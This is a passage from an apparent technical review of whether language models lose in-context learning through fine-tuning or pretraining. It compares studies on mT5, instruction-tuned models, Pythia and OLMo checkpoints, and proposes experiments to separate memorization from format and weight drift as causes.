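| Test | Before fine-tuning | Tuned on RTE | Tuned on RTE with an example in every prompt | Tuned on RTE and English–French translation | Two-stage tuning on RTE |
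|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 46.43 | 73.21 | 78.57 | 80.36 | 66.07 |
| TriviaQA | 17.58 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 15.76 | 17.64 |
| English–German translation | 3.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.02 |
| XSum (summarization) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 7.02 |

This loss is general, but it doesn't look like a shift from in-context to in-weights learning. To answer TriviaQA questions, the model must recall facts from its weights, and the example in the prompt mostly shows what kind of answer to give. The tuned model therefore lost access to its stored knowledge as well as its ability to follow the example. A shift to in-weights learning would, if anything, have preserved its accuracy on TriviaQA.

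To find out what the model learned first, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels in RTE. The model could still learn from the shuffled data to answer "True" or "False", but the labels no longer depended on the sentences. At the first step of fine-tuning, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps the similarity had dropped to around 0.2, and by then nearly all the answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". The model had adopted the format before it had fully learned the task. If competition with memorized answers were the cause, we would expect the opposite order, because memory has to become accurate before it can displace in-context learning.

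Two-stage tuning first trains only a "soft prompt", a short series of vectors placed before the input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The soft prompt absorbs most of the format. The model then trains on the same data with the soft prompt fixed. When the soft prompt is then removed, the model can still perform other tasks. With the soft prompt, it scored 92.78% on RTE, compared with 92.06% for ordinary fine-tuning, so it had learned the task just as well. Training both together did not work, which shows that the order of training matters and that the extra parameters alone are not enough.

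Adding translation to the training data also restored most of the TriviaQA score, although summarization and German translation remained poor. The data still included all the RTE questions and answers, so the model had no less to memorize, but the examples no longer all shared one format. This is strong evidence that format caused most of the loss on TriviaQA.

Putting an RTE example in every training prompt did not help. This agrees with the later result in *Contrast Matters* that unrelated examples give little protection, and it counts against the idea that fine-tuning harms in-context learning only because its prompts lack examples.

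Wang and colleagues did not measure how many RTE answers the model had memorized, so they did not test the shared-cause view directly. Their results show that a severe general loss can occur without the cause that view proposes. The order of events also matches what the underfitting account of transience implies. Format specialization could therefore share a cause with transience even if competition with memory explains neither.

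These results come from mT5, an older model without instruction tuning, whereas current assistants have been trained on tasks in many formats. The mixed-task result suggests that this variety would make a complete loss of in-context learning less likely.

### An ability that a chat template hides

In 2024, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* reported a milder loss in instruction-tuned models. The researchers used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. They compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, and averaged the results of 400 tests that varied the text's length and the sentence's position. Most models made more errors after instruction tuning.

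The errors depended on the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Without the template, the tuned models made far fewer errors, and some did better than their pretrained versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat retrieved 92.1% of the keywords in the hidden sentence with the template and 95.8% without it. The effect was sometimes slight, as with the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat, which retrieved 99.2% with the template and 99.8% without it. Instruction tuning had evidently preserved the models' ability to retrieve information, but the template made them less likely to use it.

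In the attention heads that the researchers examined, the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the assistant's, even in models that made no errors on texts of the length used for this analysis. To test whether this shift contributed to the errors, they raised attention to the user's text in the two Llama-2 models. This recovered about 30% of the gap in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. They chose the strength of the adjustment using the same test, so these figures may be somewhat too high. On DROP, which requires arithmetic or sorting with facts from a passage, the adjustment slightly lowered the scores. Reduced attention to the user's text therefore explains the errors at most in part.

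The paper attributes the loss to instruction data that seldom require the context, often because the model learned the answer in pretraining. When the researchers added a special indicator to the fine-tuning examples that do require the context and to the test prompts, the models did better on tasks that depend on context.

This explanation resembles the one *Contrast Matters* suggests, since in both cases the model learns to discount context it does not need. But the competing knowledge came from pretraining, and the paper did not measure whether the models had memorized the answers in their fine-tuning data. The loss is general, because the test does not rely on such answers, but it also depends on the template. Researchers should therefore test in-context learning with more than one prompt format before concluding that a fine-tuned model has lost it.

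### Learning new documents

Short questions with fixed answers are unusually narrow training data. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned models on whole documents instead. Documents have no single answer format, and their earlier sentences often help to predict later ones. One collection contained 5,000 synthetic news articles with facts that contradicted the models' existing knowledge, and the other contained 3,226 biomedical documents. The four models had between 3 and 8 billion weights and had already gone through post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches skills such as following instructions.

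In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost nearly 15 points on a test of following instructions and more than 25 on mathematics after ordinary fine-tuning. The losses were mostly confined to skills that post-training had improved, and reasoning and knowledge tests that had gained little from it showed "negligible degradation". The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more it declined after fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning returns a model toward its pretrained behaviour.

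In-context learning first develops in pretraining, so this pattern suggests that it should survive fine-tuning on documents fairly well. That would be a problem for a strong version of the shared-cause view, because these models did store new information in their weights, which the researchers checked by asking about the new facts. But this is only an inference, because none of the seven benchmarks was designed to measure in-context learning, and the study did not relate how much a model memorized to how it used the prompt. Instruction following, which also relies on information in the prompt, was among the skills that declined most.

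The method that the researchers propose is relevant here because it deliberately moves information from the context into the weights. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training learns to make the same prediction without seeing the beginning, by minimizing

KL[P_teacher(next sentence | earlier sentences) ‖ P_student(next sentence)]

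where KL measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The student can match the teacher only by storing what the earlier sentences conveyed. If storing such information inevitably damaged general abilities, this method should do considerable harm. When the researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in place of ordinary fine-tuning, the losses in instruction following and mathematics stayed below 5 points, and the model learned more of the new material. How training puts information into the weights therefore seems to matter at least as much for these skills as how much it puts there.

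## Observations of in-context ability during language-model pretraining

The shared-cause view would be stronger if transience also occurred in models trained on ordinary text. Competition with memory would then already weaken in-context learning during pretraining, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset might only speed up the process. Researchers can look for this in the checkpoints that some developers publish, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In the open models studied this way, ordinary few-shot accuracy has levelled off or stayed stable, and the reported declines are in narrower abilities.

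### Learning about tokens the model has never seen

The decline most like the one on Omniglot involves unfamiliar tokens. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and this vector holds much of what the model has learned about the token. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced the embeddings of one or more words in a prompt with random vectors. A model that still does the task must be relying on the prompt's structure, much as a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug". Anand and colleagues call this structural in-context learning. Conditional in-context learning, which most other studies measure, means doing the task with ordinary embeddings.

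The researchers first looked for transient in-context learning in the MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to judge whether each word was a noun or an adjective. On sentences like "The dog is happy" with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy", the probe's accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. The researchers also swapped the words, as in "The happy is dog", so that each word's position conflicted with its usual part of speech. As training went on, the probe's answers depended less on position and more on the usual part of speech. This looks like a shift from context to memory in models trained on real text, although a probe shows only what a model's vectors contain, not how the model uses them.

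A second test gave the generative model Pythia-1.4B syllogisms of the form "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are". The model was correct if it assigned a higher probability to Z than to Y, so guessing would score 50%. When all three terms were ordinary letters, accuracy rose throughout training until it was nearly perfect. When X was a random vector, accuracy rose sharply early in training and then fell below chance.

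A score below chance means the model favoured Y. It can't have memorized that answer, because training never linked the random vector to anything. Y is the term that followed X in the first premise, so simple copying by an induction head would produce it. Anand and colleagues don't interpret the errors this way, but the pattern suggests the model still used its prompt, though more crudely. In Gemini Nano, by contrast, some of the wrong answers were memorized.

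Memorization may still have played a part. In small models that Anand and colleagues trained on an artificial part-of-speech task, structural in-context learning vanished just as the embeddings began to encode each word's part of speech, perhaps because the rest of the network had come to depend on that information. The small models mostly kept their conditional in-context learning, except when a few words dominated the data. Penalizing large weights more heavily did little to prevent the structural loss, although such a penalty had stopped the decline in Singh and colleagues' Omniglot experiments. The two kinds of transience therefore probably differ in more than the test used to detect them.

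This loss would also rarely affect ordinary prompts. A tokenizer normally splits an invented name such as Kjheergg into tokens seen in training, so Gemini Nano's failure to copy that name does not necessarily involve untrained embeddings.

### Fine-tuning that adds an in-context ability

If models lose structural in-context learning because they rely on their embeddings, making the embeddings unreliable should preserve it. Anand and colleagues tested this with active forgetting, an existing method that periodically resets all the embeddings, here every 1,000 steps. Their small models kept the structural ability but could no longer store anything about particular words. The researchers then introduced temporary forgetting, which stops the resets after the first part of training. With enough resets, the models used context for rare and unseen words and memory for common ones, even after the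 resets stopped.

For fine-tuning, they used a milder version that preserves a pretrained model's vocabulary. At every step they replaced about 10% of the tokens in the training text with random vectors, then restored the original embeddings after the step. After 2,000 steps of this on Wikipedia text, GPT-2 large's accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token had risen from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters had barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, accuracy with unseen tokens was still well below chance.

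Further training can therefore strengthen in-context learning when it helps the model predict the data. It is unclear whether fine-tuning restored a lost ability, because the researchers tracked the ability's rise and fall in Pythia but did not show that GPT-2 had once had it. The experiment also doesn't test whether the method would preserve in-context learning in a model that is memorizing a few fixed answers, because Wikipedia text is far more varied than the narrow datasets that have caused losses elsewhere.

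### Repeated text and the damage to copying

Fine-tuning often trains a model on the same small dataset for several epochs (complete passes through the data). Repetition makes the data easier to memorize and increases the benefit of doing so. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) introduced similar repetition into pretraining in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Depending on the run, 1% to 90% of those tokens came from a small set of text repeated many times, and the rest were new.

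The damage was greatest at intermediate levels of repetition. When repeats made up a tenth of the training tokens, a model with 800 million weights did worst if 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times. It then predicted new text little better than a model with 340 million weights. Repeating a larger set fewer times or a smaller set more times did less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million weights has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose that memorizing the repeated tenth brings its loss to zero but harms the model's other predictions as much as halving its size would. The average loss is then

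0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training would favour memorizing despite the harm to everything else. The damage should be worst when the repeated set is of intermediate size, because the model can't memorize a set that is too large, and memorizing a very small one takes up little of its capacity.

Copying, measured by the loss on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, declined much more than general prediction. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful frequency, some models copied only as well as ordinary models with a third as many weights, although their loss on new text was at worst like that of a model 15% smaller. The models' attention heads also became worse at finding earlier matches, the first step in what an induction head does. This decline was equivalent, on average, to making the model about a third smaller.

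One case resembles the replacement of in-context learning by memory. In a two-layer model trained on 50% repeated data, the loss on the paragraph did not fall at all as the number of copies increased. Hernandez and colleagues write that a skip-trigram head, which predicts from stored associations between particular tokens, seems to have entirely replaced the induction head, which can copy any token. If this explanation is right, the pressure to memorize changed a circuit in a model trained on real text, as the shared-cause view requires.

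However, the evidence for this replacement is weak. The researchers measured how much each head contributed to the predictions of two-layer models and found only slight signs that the induction head had become less active or that other heads were interfering with it. They could still identify a likely induction head in the damaged model, which is hard to reconcile with complete replacement.

The evidence that repetition harms copying is stronger, because the researchers varied the repetition and kept the total amount of training the same. But they compared copying in finished models, so the results don't show whether it developed and then declined, as in transience, or never developed properly.

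These runs also differ from fine-tuning in two important ways. In most of them, much of the text was new and continued to reward copying, whereas a fine-tuning dataset may not reward it at all. Fine-tuning could therefore do more harm, although it is usually much shorter and starts from a model whose induction heads have already formed. The amount of material to memorize also differs. Eight home cities would take up almost none of Gemini Nano's capacity, so the rough calculation above can't explain why it failed to use its prompt. Memorized information could still have overridden the context, but probably not because the model lacked capacity.

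### Few-shot ability across checkpoints

Neither of these studies followed ordinary few-shot learning through pretraining. *ICLEval* (2024) did, measuring several in-context skills in TinyLlama-1.1B, Baichuan2-7B and Amber-7B. These skills improved very little after about 220 billion tokens, although the models' knowledge kept growing. Copying from ordinary text reached its best level before 10 billion tokens and stayed there. Copying from structured text, where similar entries served as distractors, peaked at 419 billion tokens and then fluctuated. The knowledge gained did not steadily displace in-context learning.

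*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and covers much longer training. It tested checkpoints of OLMo3 models with up to 32 billion weights over trillions of tokens. On ten common datasets, including sentiment, topic, mathematics and general knowledge tests, accuracy with examples in the prompt was stable throughout pretraining. This is the best available evidence against a general decline in the few-shot performance of large models. It is weaker evidence about whether models keep the ability to learn from the examples, because familiar tasks may not require it.

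Wen and colleagues therefore also reversed the labels in eight classification datasets and gave the models between 24 and 100 examples. Some checkpoints followed the examples and others reverted to the usual labels. The models moved back and forth between the two, which they call mode-hopping, and did not make a lasting switch to memorised labels like the one seen on Omniglot. Larger models followed the reversed labels more often. On IMDB film reviews, for example, the small models consistently kept to the usual labels, while the large ones often followed the prompt.

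The changes could be abrupt. In another test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the answer to the next sum broke the sequence. The largest OLMo3 model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its error was to continue a pattern from the prompt, so memorized answers can't be the cause of every change. The changes also differed between tasks. Across checkpoints, the correlation between reversed-label scores on IMDB and on SST-2, another set of film reviews, was only 0.43.

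Two checkpoints are therefore too few to establish a trend on a conflict test, and comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning should include several neighbouring checkpoints. The design of the prompt adds further uncertainty. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that the phrasing of the question, irrelevant text and the position of the conflicting statement can each change, by tens of percentage points, how often a model answers from context rather than memory.

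Some in-context abilities also appear very late. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test with made-up words whose endings change in every prompt, so memorized endings don't help. A prompt might define the endings -or (big), -um (one) and -nak (many), then give "zud-or-um" as the form for one big zud. When asked for the form for many big wugs, a model that combines the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", while a model that copies the nearest example answers "wug-or-um".

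Blocking OLMo-2-7B's attention to different parts of the prompt at successive points in pretraining showed which parts its answers depended on. At first, the answer depended most on the ending in the nearest example. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, the requested word ("many") became more important. Accuracy on a four-choice version rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the right form without choices at about 3.6 trillion. Only four of sixteen released series of checkpoints ended above the accuracy threshold, while one succeeded partly and eleven stayed below it. In a larger OLMo-2 model, the shift toward the requested word briefly reversed.

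This shows that one form of in-context learning can improve long after a model has learned basic copying. It is limited evidence against transience, because the model cannot solve this task from memory instead. But if memorizing ordinary text caused a general loss of in-context learning, that loss should eventually appear on such tasks too.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises that gave definitions and asked the model to apply them. On three datasets it had not trained on, the model used made-up or swapped labels better than a copy fine-tuned on the exercises' source documents. The exercises did not help with the word-ending test. Fine-tuning can therefore improve one use of context and leave another unchanged.

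### What a decline in induction heads means

Researchers also look for transience inside the network, such as a decline in induction heads, but this doesn't necessarily mean that few-shot learning has declined. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. They disabled each kind in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks.

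Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads reduced it only slightly, and in models with more than a billion weights, about as much as disabling random heads. But another common measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models.

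Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as they changed. Researchers comparing checkpoints could mistake this for a loss of in-context learning, even though function-vector heads contribute more to few-shot accuracy than induction heads do. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data damages copying, but this does not prove that it harms few-shot learning to the same extent, because they measured loss instead of accuracy on few-shot tasks.

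### From checkpoints to causes

A series of checkpoints can show whether an ability declines and what changes first. If in-context learning fell before a model had memorized anything relevant, memorization could not be the cause. But if memorization improves as in-context learning declines, the timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other, because the embeddings, the attention heads and the model's general knowledge are also changing. Stable few-shot scores don't rule out competition between memorization and in-context learning, because new text may keep context useful enough to prevent a decline, or a decline might begin after the last checkpoint.

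Wen and colleagues also tried to control the hops. They suspect that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. They first checked two simpler explanations. A single training step hardly changed the model's answers, so the hops were not just step-to-step noise. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the hops but did not remove them.

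They then continued training a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 checkpoint on three selections of its pretraining data. One was random, one came from data that had encouraged pattern matching in the original run, and one came from data that had encouraged correct sums. On the test in which example answers followed a sequence, the model trained on random data kept switching between the two behaviours. With each of the other selections, it settled into the behaviour the data was chosen to encourage.

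This is causal evidence that recent training data can determine how a model uses its prompt, as it does in fine-tuning under the shared-cause view. But the experiment was small and covered one arithmetic test, in which even the shallow solution copied a pattern from the context. The researchers did not vary how easy the data was to memorize or measure how much capacity each solution used, so competition for capacity remains a conjecture.

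## How the two settings differ and what each view predicts

Nobody has yet run the same fine-tuning experiment on both a small transformer and a language model, so any comparison has to account for differences between the existing studies. Some of these differences make a shared cause more plausible than it first appears, and others make it less plausible.

### Prompts, training length, size and data

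The biggest difference is whether the training prompts contain useful examples. In the bursty from-scratch runs they always do, whereas Gemini Nano's fine-tuning prompts contained only a question. With no examples to copy from, in-context learning might decline in fine-tuning for a simpler reason than the one behind transience. If competition with memory is the cause, the decline should come sooner in fine-tuning than in the from-scratch runs, because only memory can help the model answer the fine-tuning prompts.

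Fine-tuning's shorter length does not rule out a shared cause, because memorization depends more on how often each pairing recurs than on the total number of steps. The Omniglot runs of 2023 lasted up to 50 million steps, while mT5 lost its few-shot performance within 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the two-layer model, in-context learning had largely faded after about 20 million sequences, or roughly 1,600 queries per character. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with eight questions per step would show each of eight facts 1,000 times. By this count, fine-tuning can last long enough for memorization to replace in-context learning.

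The number of updates still limits how far the weights can move. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. Singh and colleagues trained the two-layer model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which was also the peak rate when He and Hu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. But Llama received only 5,000 updates, while in-context learning in the small model took about 600,000 to fade. A similar rearrangement in Llama would have to happen in far fewer updates. This is possible because thousands of small changes add up across a wide network, but nobody has shown that it happens.

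The small transformers are typically 64 numbers wide, while language models are thousands wide. In the two-layer model, eight second-layer heads hold 12,800 links between characters and labels, and Singh and colleagues suspect that these links overlap in the same weights. Learning a few facts in fine-tuning would not crowd a language model in this way. This difference counts against the shared-cause view if in-context learning and memorization compete for capacity, but not if memorization wins by giving a stronger signal for its own answer.

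Differences in the data support the shared-cause view. A narrow fine-tuning dataset often repeats a few facts at equal rates, so it lacks the variety and uneven frequencies that Singh and colleagues expected to delay transience in text. It resembles the Omniglot data more closely than pretraining text does. Competition could therefore explain why few-shot accuracy is stable through pretraining and then drops in fine-tuning.

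Fine-tuning also repeats whole prompts word for word, whereas the Omniglot models have to recognize a character in contexts that keep changing. A fine-tuned model can therefore link an answer to one exact prompt, as Gemini Nano's response to an added sentence about the weather suggests. That link could override a prompt about Kaitlyn without affecting how the model learns a new task, which makes a local loss of in-context learning more likely than a general one.

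### A pretrained start and a third possible cause

A small transformer starts from random weights, but a language model has already learned to use its context before fine-tuning begins. Long pretraining could make that ability more robust or more fragile.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on several reasoning and question-answering benchmarks, dropping to about the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The paper found no such drop in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

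The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in their learning rate when pretraining stopped. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights then damaged predictions of ordinary web text more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for the new task removed this extra damage on some tasks but not on others.

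Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network of width d that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if someone then adds noise of variance γ² to the weights, the learned feature amplifies it, which raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. The net change in the loss after noise is

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Once the strength σ of the remaining features drops below 2dγ² (0.5 for d = 100 and γ = 0.05), learning another one improves the pretrained model but makes the disturbed model worse. In the fine-tuning version of the model, a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays this turning point, but the model then learns the new task less well.

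Random noise doesn't make a model memorize anything, so it can do this kind of damage without competition between strategies. Such damage is a third possible cause of the loss after fine-tuning, alongside competition and learned habits of format or zero-shot prompting. In 2023, Singh and colleagues also warned that training small models for too long might make them lose in-context learning. But transience would weaken the ability during pretraining, whereas Springer and colleagues' models improved during pretraining and got worse only when their weights were changed afterward. The Springer study's main weakness for this question is that it measured text prediction and general benchmarks instead of in-context learning.

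A case from outside language fits their account. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models that predict entries in a table from example rows. At learning rates of 0.01 or more, the models lost their in-context ability and gave almost the same output for every input. The apparent memorization reflected biases already present in the datasets. The result shows that in-context learning can collapse without competition, but these learning rates are unusually high, so it doesn't show that this happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

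Milder training can also weaken a model's use of context. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used an artificial grammar with four levels, in which each symbol expands into a pair of symbols and has several interchangeable expansions. They pretrained transformers on all the expansions, then continued training on new sequences that used only half of them. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still use it to predict what followed. That ability lasted for orders of magnitude more steps before it also faded.

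The restricted grammar had no new rules, and the sequences were always fresh, so the models had no new pairings to memorize. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random differences between training batches, which gradually push the weights away from their pretrained values. To test this, they changed the training objective so that it no longer pushed against expansions the model had already suppressed, and the slow loss followed the same course. The models had learned the meaning of the deleted expansions in pretraining and only had to recognize them, so the ability measured is not quite in-context learning. The result still shows that a model can lose some of its use of context without memorizing anything new.

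### A table of predictions

The table lists each view's predictions. Those without a cited source are inferences from the view. The separate-cause column covers three possible causes (a learned format, prompts without useful examples, and weight drift), whose predictions sometimes differ.

| What varies or is measured | Shared-cause view | Separate-cause view | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
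| Time course | In-context learning falls as memorized answers become accurate | Format takes over before the answers are learned, or drift does damage long afterward | mT5 learned the format first; Luo and colleagues saw a late loss |
| Number of repetitions | Chan and colleagues expect a shift to memory as the same inputs recur | Only the total number of steps matters | Repeated text harmed copying in pretraining; untested in fine-tuning |
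| Number of distinct facts | At equal repetition, more facts override more prompts and use more capacity | No effect if format and steps stay the same | Untested |
| Model width | Wider models lose less, as in Singh and colleagues' 2023 runs | Little effect from format or missing examples | Untested in fine-tuning |
| Weight decay | Singh and colleagues expect it to protect in-context learning | Luo and colleagues expect it to speed the loss | Each result holds in its own setting |
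| Examples in fine-tuning prompts | Useful ones slow the loss, and exact matches stop it | Useful ones prevent the loss if their absence causes it, but not if format does | Relevant examples helped in translation; RTE examples did not save mT5 |
| Spread to unmemorized inputs | Local at first, general if memory takes over shared parts | General from the start | Local in Gemini Nano, general in mT5 |
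| Recovery in a new prompt format | Little, if the model still recalls the fact in that format | Substantial if format is the cause | Dropping the chat template restored much retrieval |
| Layers that change | Heads that link items in the context | Lee and colleagues predict changes in the query-key weights; drift affects all layers | Freezing either attention or feed-forward layers helped Llama-2 |

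### The most informative predictions

The two rows on memorization, for repetitions and distinct facts, bear most directly on the dispute. Researchers have to vary them separately, because adding facts to a run of fixed length makes each one recur less often. For example, 8,000 fine-tuning questions could cover 8 facts 1,000 times each, 80 facts 100 times each, or 800 facts 10 times each. If the loss depends on how firmly the model memorizes each fact, it should shrink from the first dataset to the last. If format or missing examples are responsible, all three should do about the same damage, since they have the same form and length. Repeating each of the 800 facts 1,000 times would show whether the amount of stored information adds to the damage.

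Timing can also separate the causes, especially when compared across learning rates. When training keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the distance it moves grows with the learning rate times the number of steps. Random pushes partly cancel, so the distance grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a change happen in a third as many steps if a steady push causes it, and in a ninth as many if noise does. Luo and colleagues found the steady-push pattern when their models stopped producing the deleted expansions, and the noise pattern when the models lost the ability to use them in context.

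Nobody has applied this test to in-context learning after fine-tuning on fixed answers. Training steadily pushes the model toward memorizing those answers, so in the simplest case a loss due to competition should follow the factor of three. A loss due to format would follow the same factor but appear earlier. The test can therefore separate drift from competition and format, but researchers would still need to track recall of the answers to tell those two apart.

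Weight decay is the only factor on which papers on the two sides predict opposite effects. It shrinks all weights toward zero. This can hinder memorization, as in the Omniglot runs, but it also moves a pretrained model away from the weights that support its existing abilities. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay starts to matter after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. At η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, that is a million steps. Ordinary fine-tuning is much shorter than that, so a test of these predictions would need stronger decay.

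Applying weight decay to the whole network might give misleading results, because Nguyen and Reddy's competition model also predicts a loss of in-context learning when the penalty falls mainly on the attention weights. Applying it only to the feed-forward layers would be more informative. If those layers store the new answers, decay there should slow memorization and protect in-context learning. If drift is the cause, decay there should give no protection and might make the loss worse.

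Changing the prompt format is the easiest test to run. If in-context learning recovers in a new format, the old format may have caused the loss, or the new one may have made the memorized answer harder to recall. Competition would also predict recovery in the second case. To distinguish the two, researchers should also ask each question in the new format without any context. Recovery counts against competition only if the model still gives the memorized answer without context.

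Brief retraining could also help distinguish the two, since quick recovery after fine-tuning would suggest that the model had suppressed in-context learning rather than lost it. Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but for a while it recovered the language at once when the researchers returned French to the training data. After about 100 steps, when the model's internal representation of French had begun to deteriorate, relearning was much slower. In some cases, they found a similar gap between output and internal change in two Qwen coding models.

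Some results would not help distinguish the two views because both predict them. Useful examples in the fine-tuning prompts should protect in-context learning whether it fades because memory outcompetes it or because training never rewards it. A penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values should also help under every account, since it limits drift and makes new answers harder to store. Luo and colleagues found that such a penalty could preserve the use of deleted expansions indefinitely, but this finding would not show which process the penalty had stopped.

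The row on layers is also of limited use. In He and Hu's test with arbitrary labels, full fine-tuning cut the accuracy gap from 0.306 to 0.188. The gap was 0.302 when they froze the attention layers, which would fit Lee and colleagues' account of missing examples. It was 0.275 when they froze the feed-forward layers, which would fit a competition account in which feed-forward layers store memories. But both results could also arise because freezing layers reduces how much the network can change, and the confidence intervals overlap.

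### A decisive experiment

The most useful experiment would fine-tune a small transformer in which the mechanism of transience is already known. The two-layer model from 2025 is the best candidate. Singh and colleagues made 12,984 character classes and trained the model on 12,800 of them, which leaves 184 unseen. A researcher could fine-tune on 64 of these and test on the other 120. Each of the 64 would get a label the model already uses for another character, so that no copy of the model has to learn a new output.

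The experiment would start from the checkpoint that follows swapped labels most often. Four copies of it would train for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. The 64 characters would keep fixed labels in two copies and get new labels with every sequence in the other two. Within each pair, the context would include a matching example for one copy and only unrelated characters for the other. The table shows what should happen to in-context learning on the 120 reserved characters if the cause is memory taking over shared parts of the network, or if it is prompts without useful examples.

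| Labels in fine-tuning | Matching example in the prompt | If competition with memory is the cause | If prompts without useful examples are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | Slow loss | No loss |
| Fixed | No | Fast loss | Loss |
| Changing | Yes | No loss | No loss |
| Changing | No | Little or no loss | Loss |

Training with fixed labels and no matching examples in the context resembles the Gemini Nano experiment, and both causes predict a loss of in-context learning there. Fixed labels with matching examples are a more informative test, because the context stays useful and only memorization could displace its use. When the labels change and there are no matching examples, copying from the context never helps, but the model has nothing to memorize, so memorization could not explain a loss.

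Three further copies of the model would test other explanations. The first would continue training on the original data. In-context learning will eventually fade in this model anyway, so fine-tuning counts as the cause only if it makes the loss happen sooner. The second would train on fixed labels, with a drawing in the context identical to the query. This prevented transience in models trained from scratch, and should prevent the loss here too if the cause is the same. The third would get no further training, but its weights would be changed by random noise as large as the weight changes in the fine-tuned copies. If it lost as much in-context learning as they did, the size of the change would be enough to explain the loss.

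Every copy would be tested with swapped labels at frequent checkpoints, on the 64 fine-tuned characters and on a sample of the original 12,800. The reserved characters have no memorized labels, so their test would use arbitrary ones. Another test would leave the memorized label out of the prompt to show whether a copy has learned the hybrid strategy or answers from memory alone. Fine-tuning might lead to either, depending on whether the fine-tuning prompts contain matching examples.

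Layer swaps would then show whether the network changes in the same way as in transience. The researcher would replace the first layer of each fine-tuned copy with the one from the starting checkpoint and keep the fine-tuned second layer. If in-context learning returns, the damage lies mainly in the first layer, as it does in models trained from scratch. The reverse swap, which puts a fine-tuned first layer into the starting model, should then remove the ability. Layers from different checkpoints can also fail because they no longer work together, so the copy with changing labels and matching examples serves as a control. It should keep its in-context learning, and its layers should remain interchangeable with the original ones.

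The experiment cannot test whether format specialization causes a loss, because every task in this model has the same output format. It would also need to be run from several random initializations and repeated in the 12-layer model, which has feed-forward layers. But it could show whether fine-tuning can trigger transience, and it would take far less compute than experiments on language models.

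### The matching test on a language model

An OLMo model would suit the corresponding test because its developers have released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The fine-tuning data would ask where invented people live. Each person's city would stay fixed in half of the copies and change every time in the other half. Some prompts would first state where the person lives, and others would contain only the question. The names should use familiar tokens, since Gemini Nano's garbled versions of "Kjheergg" are hard to interpret.

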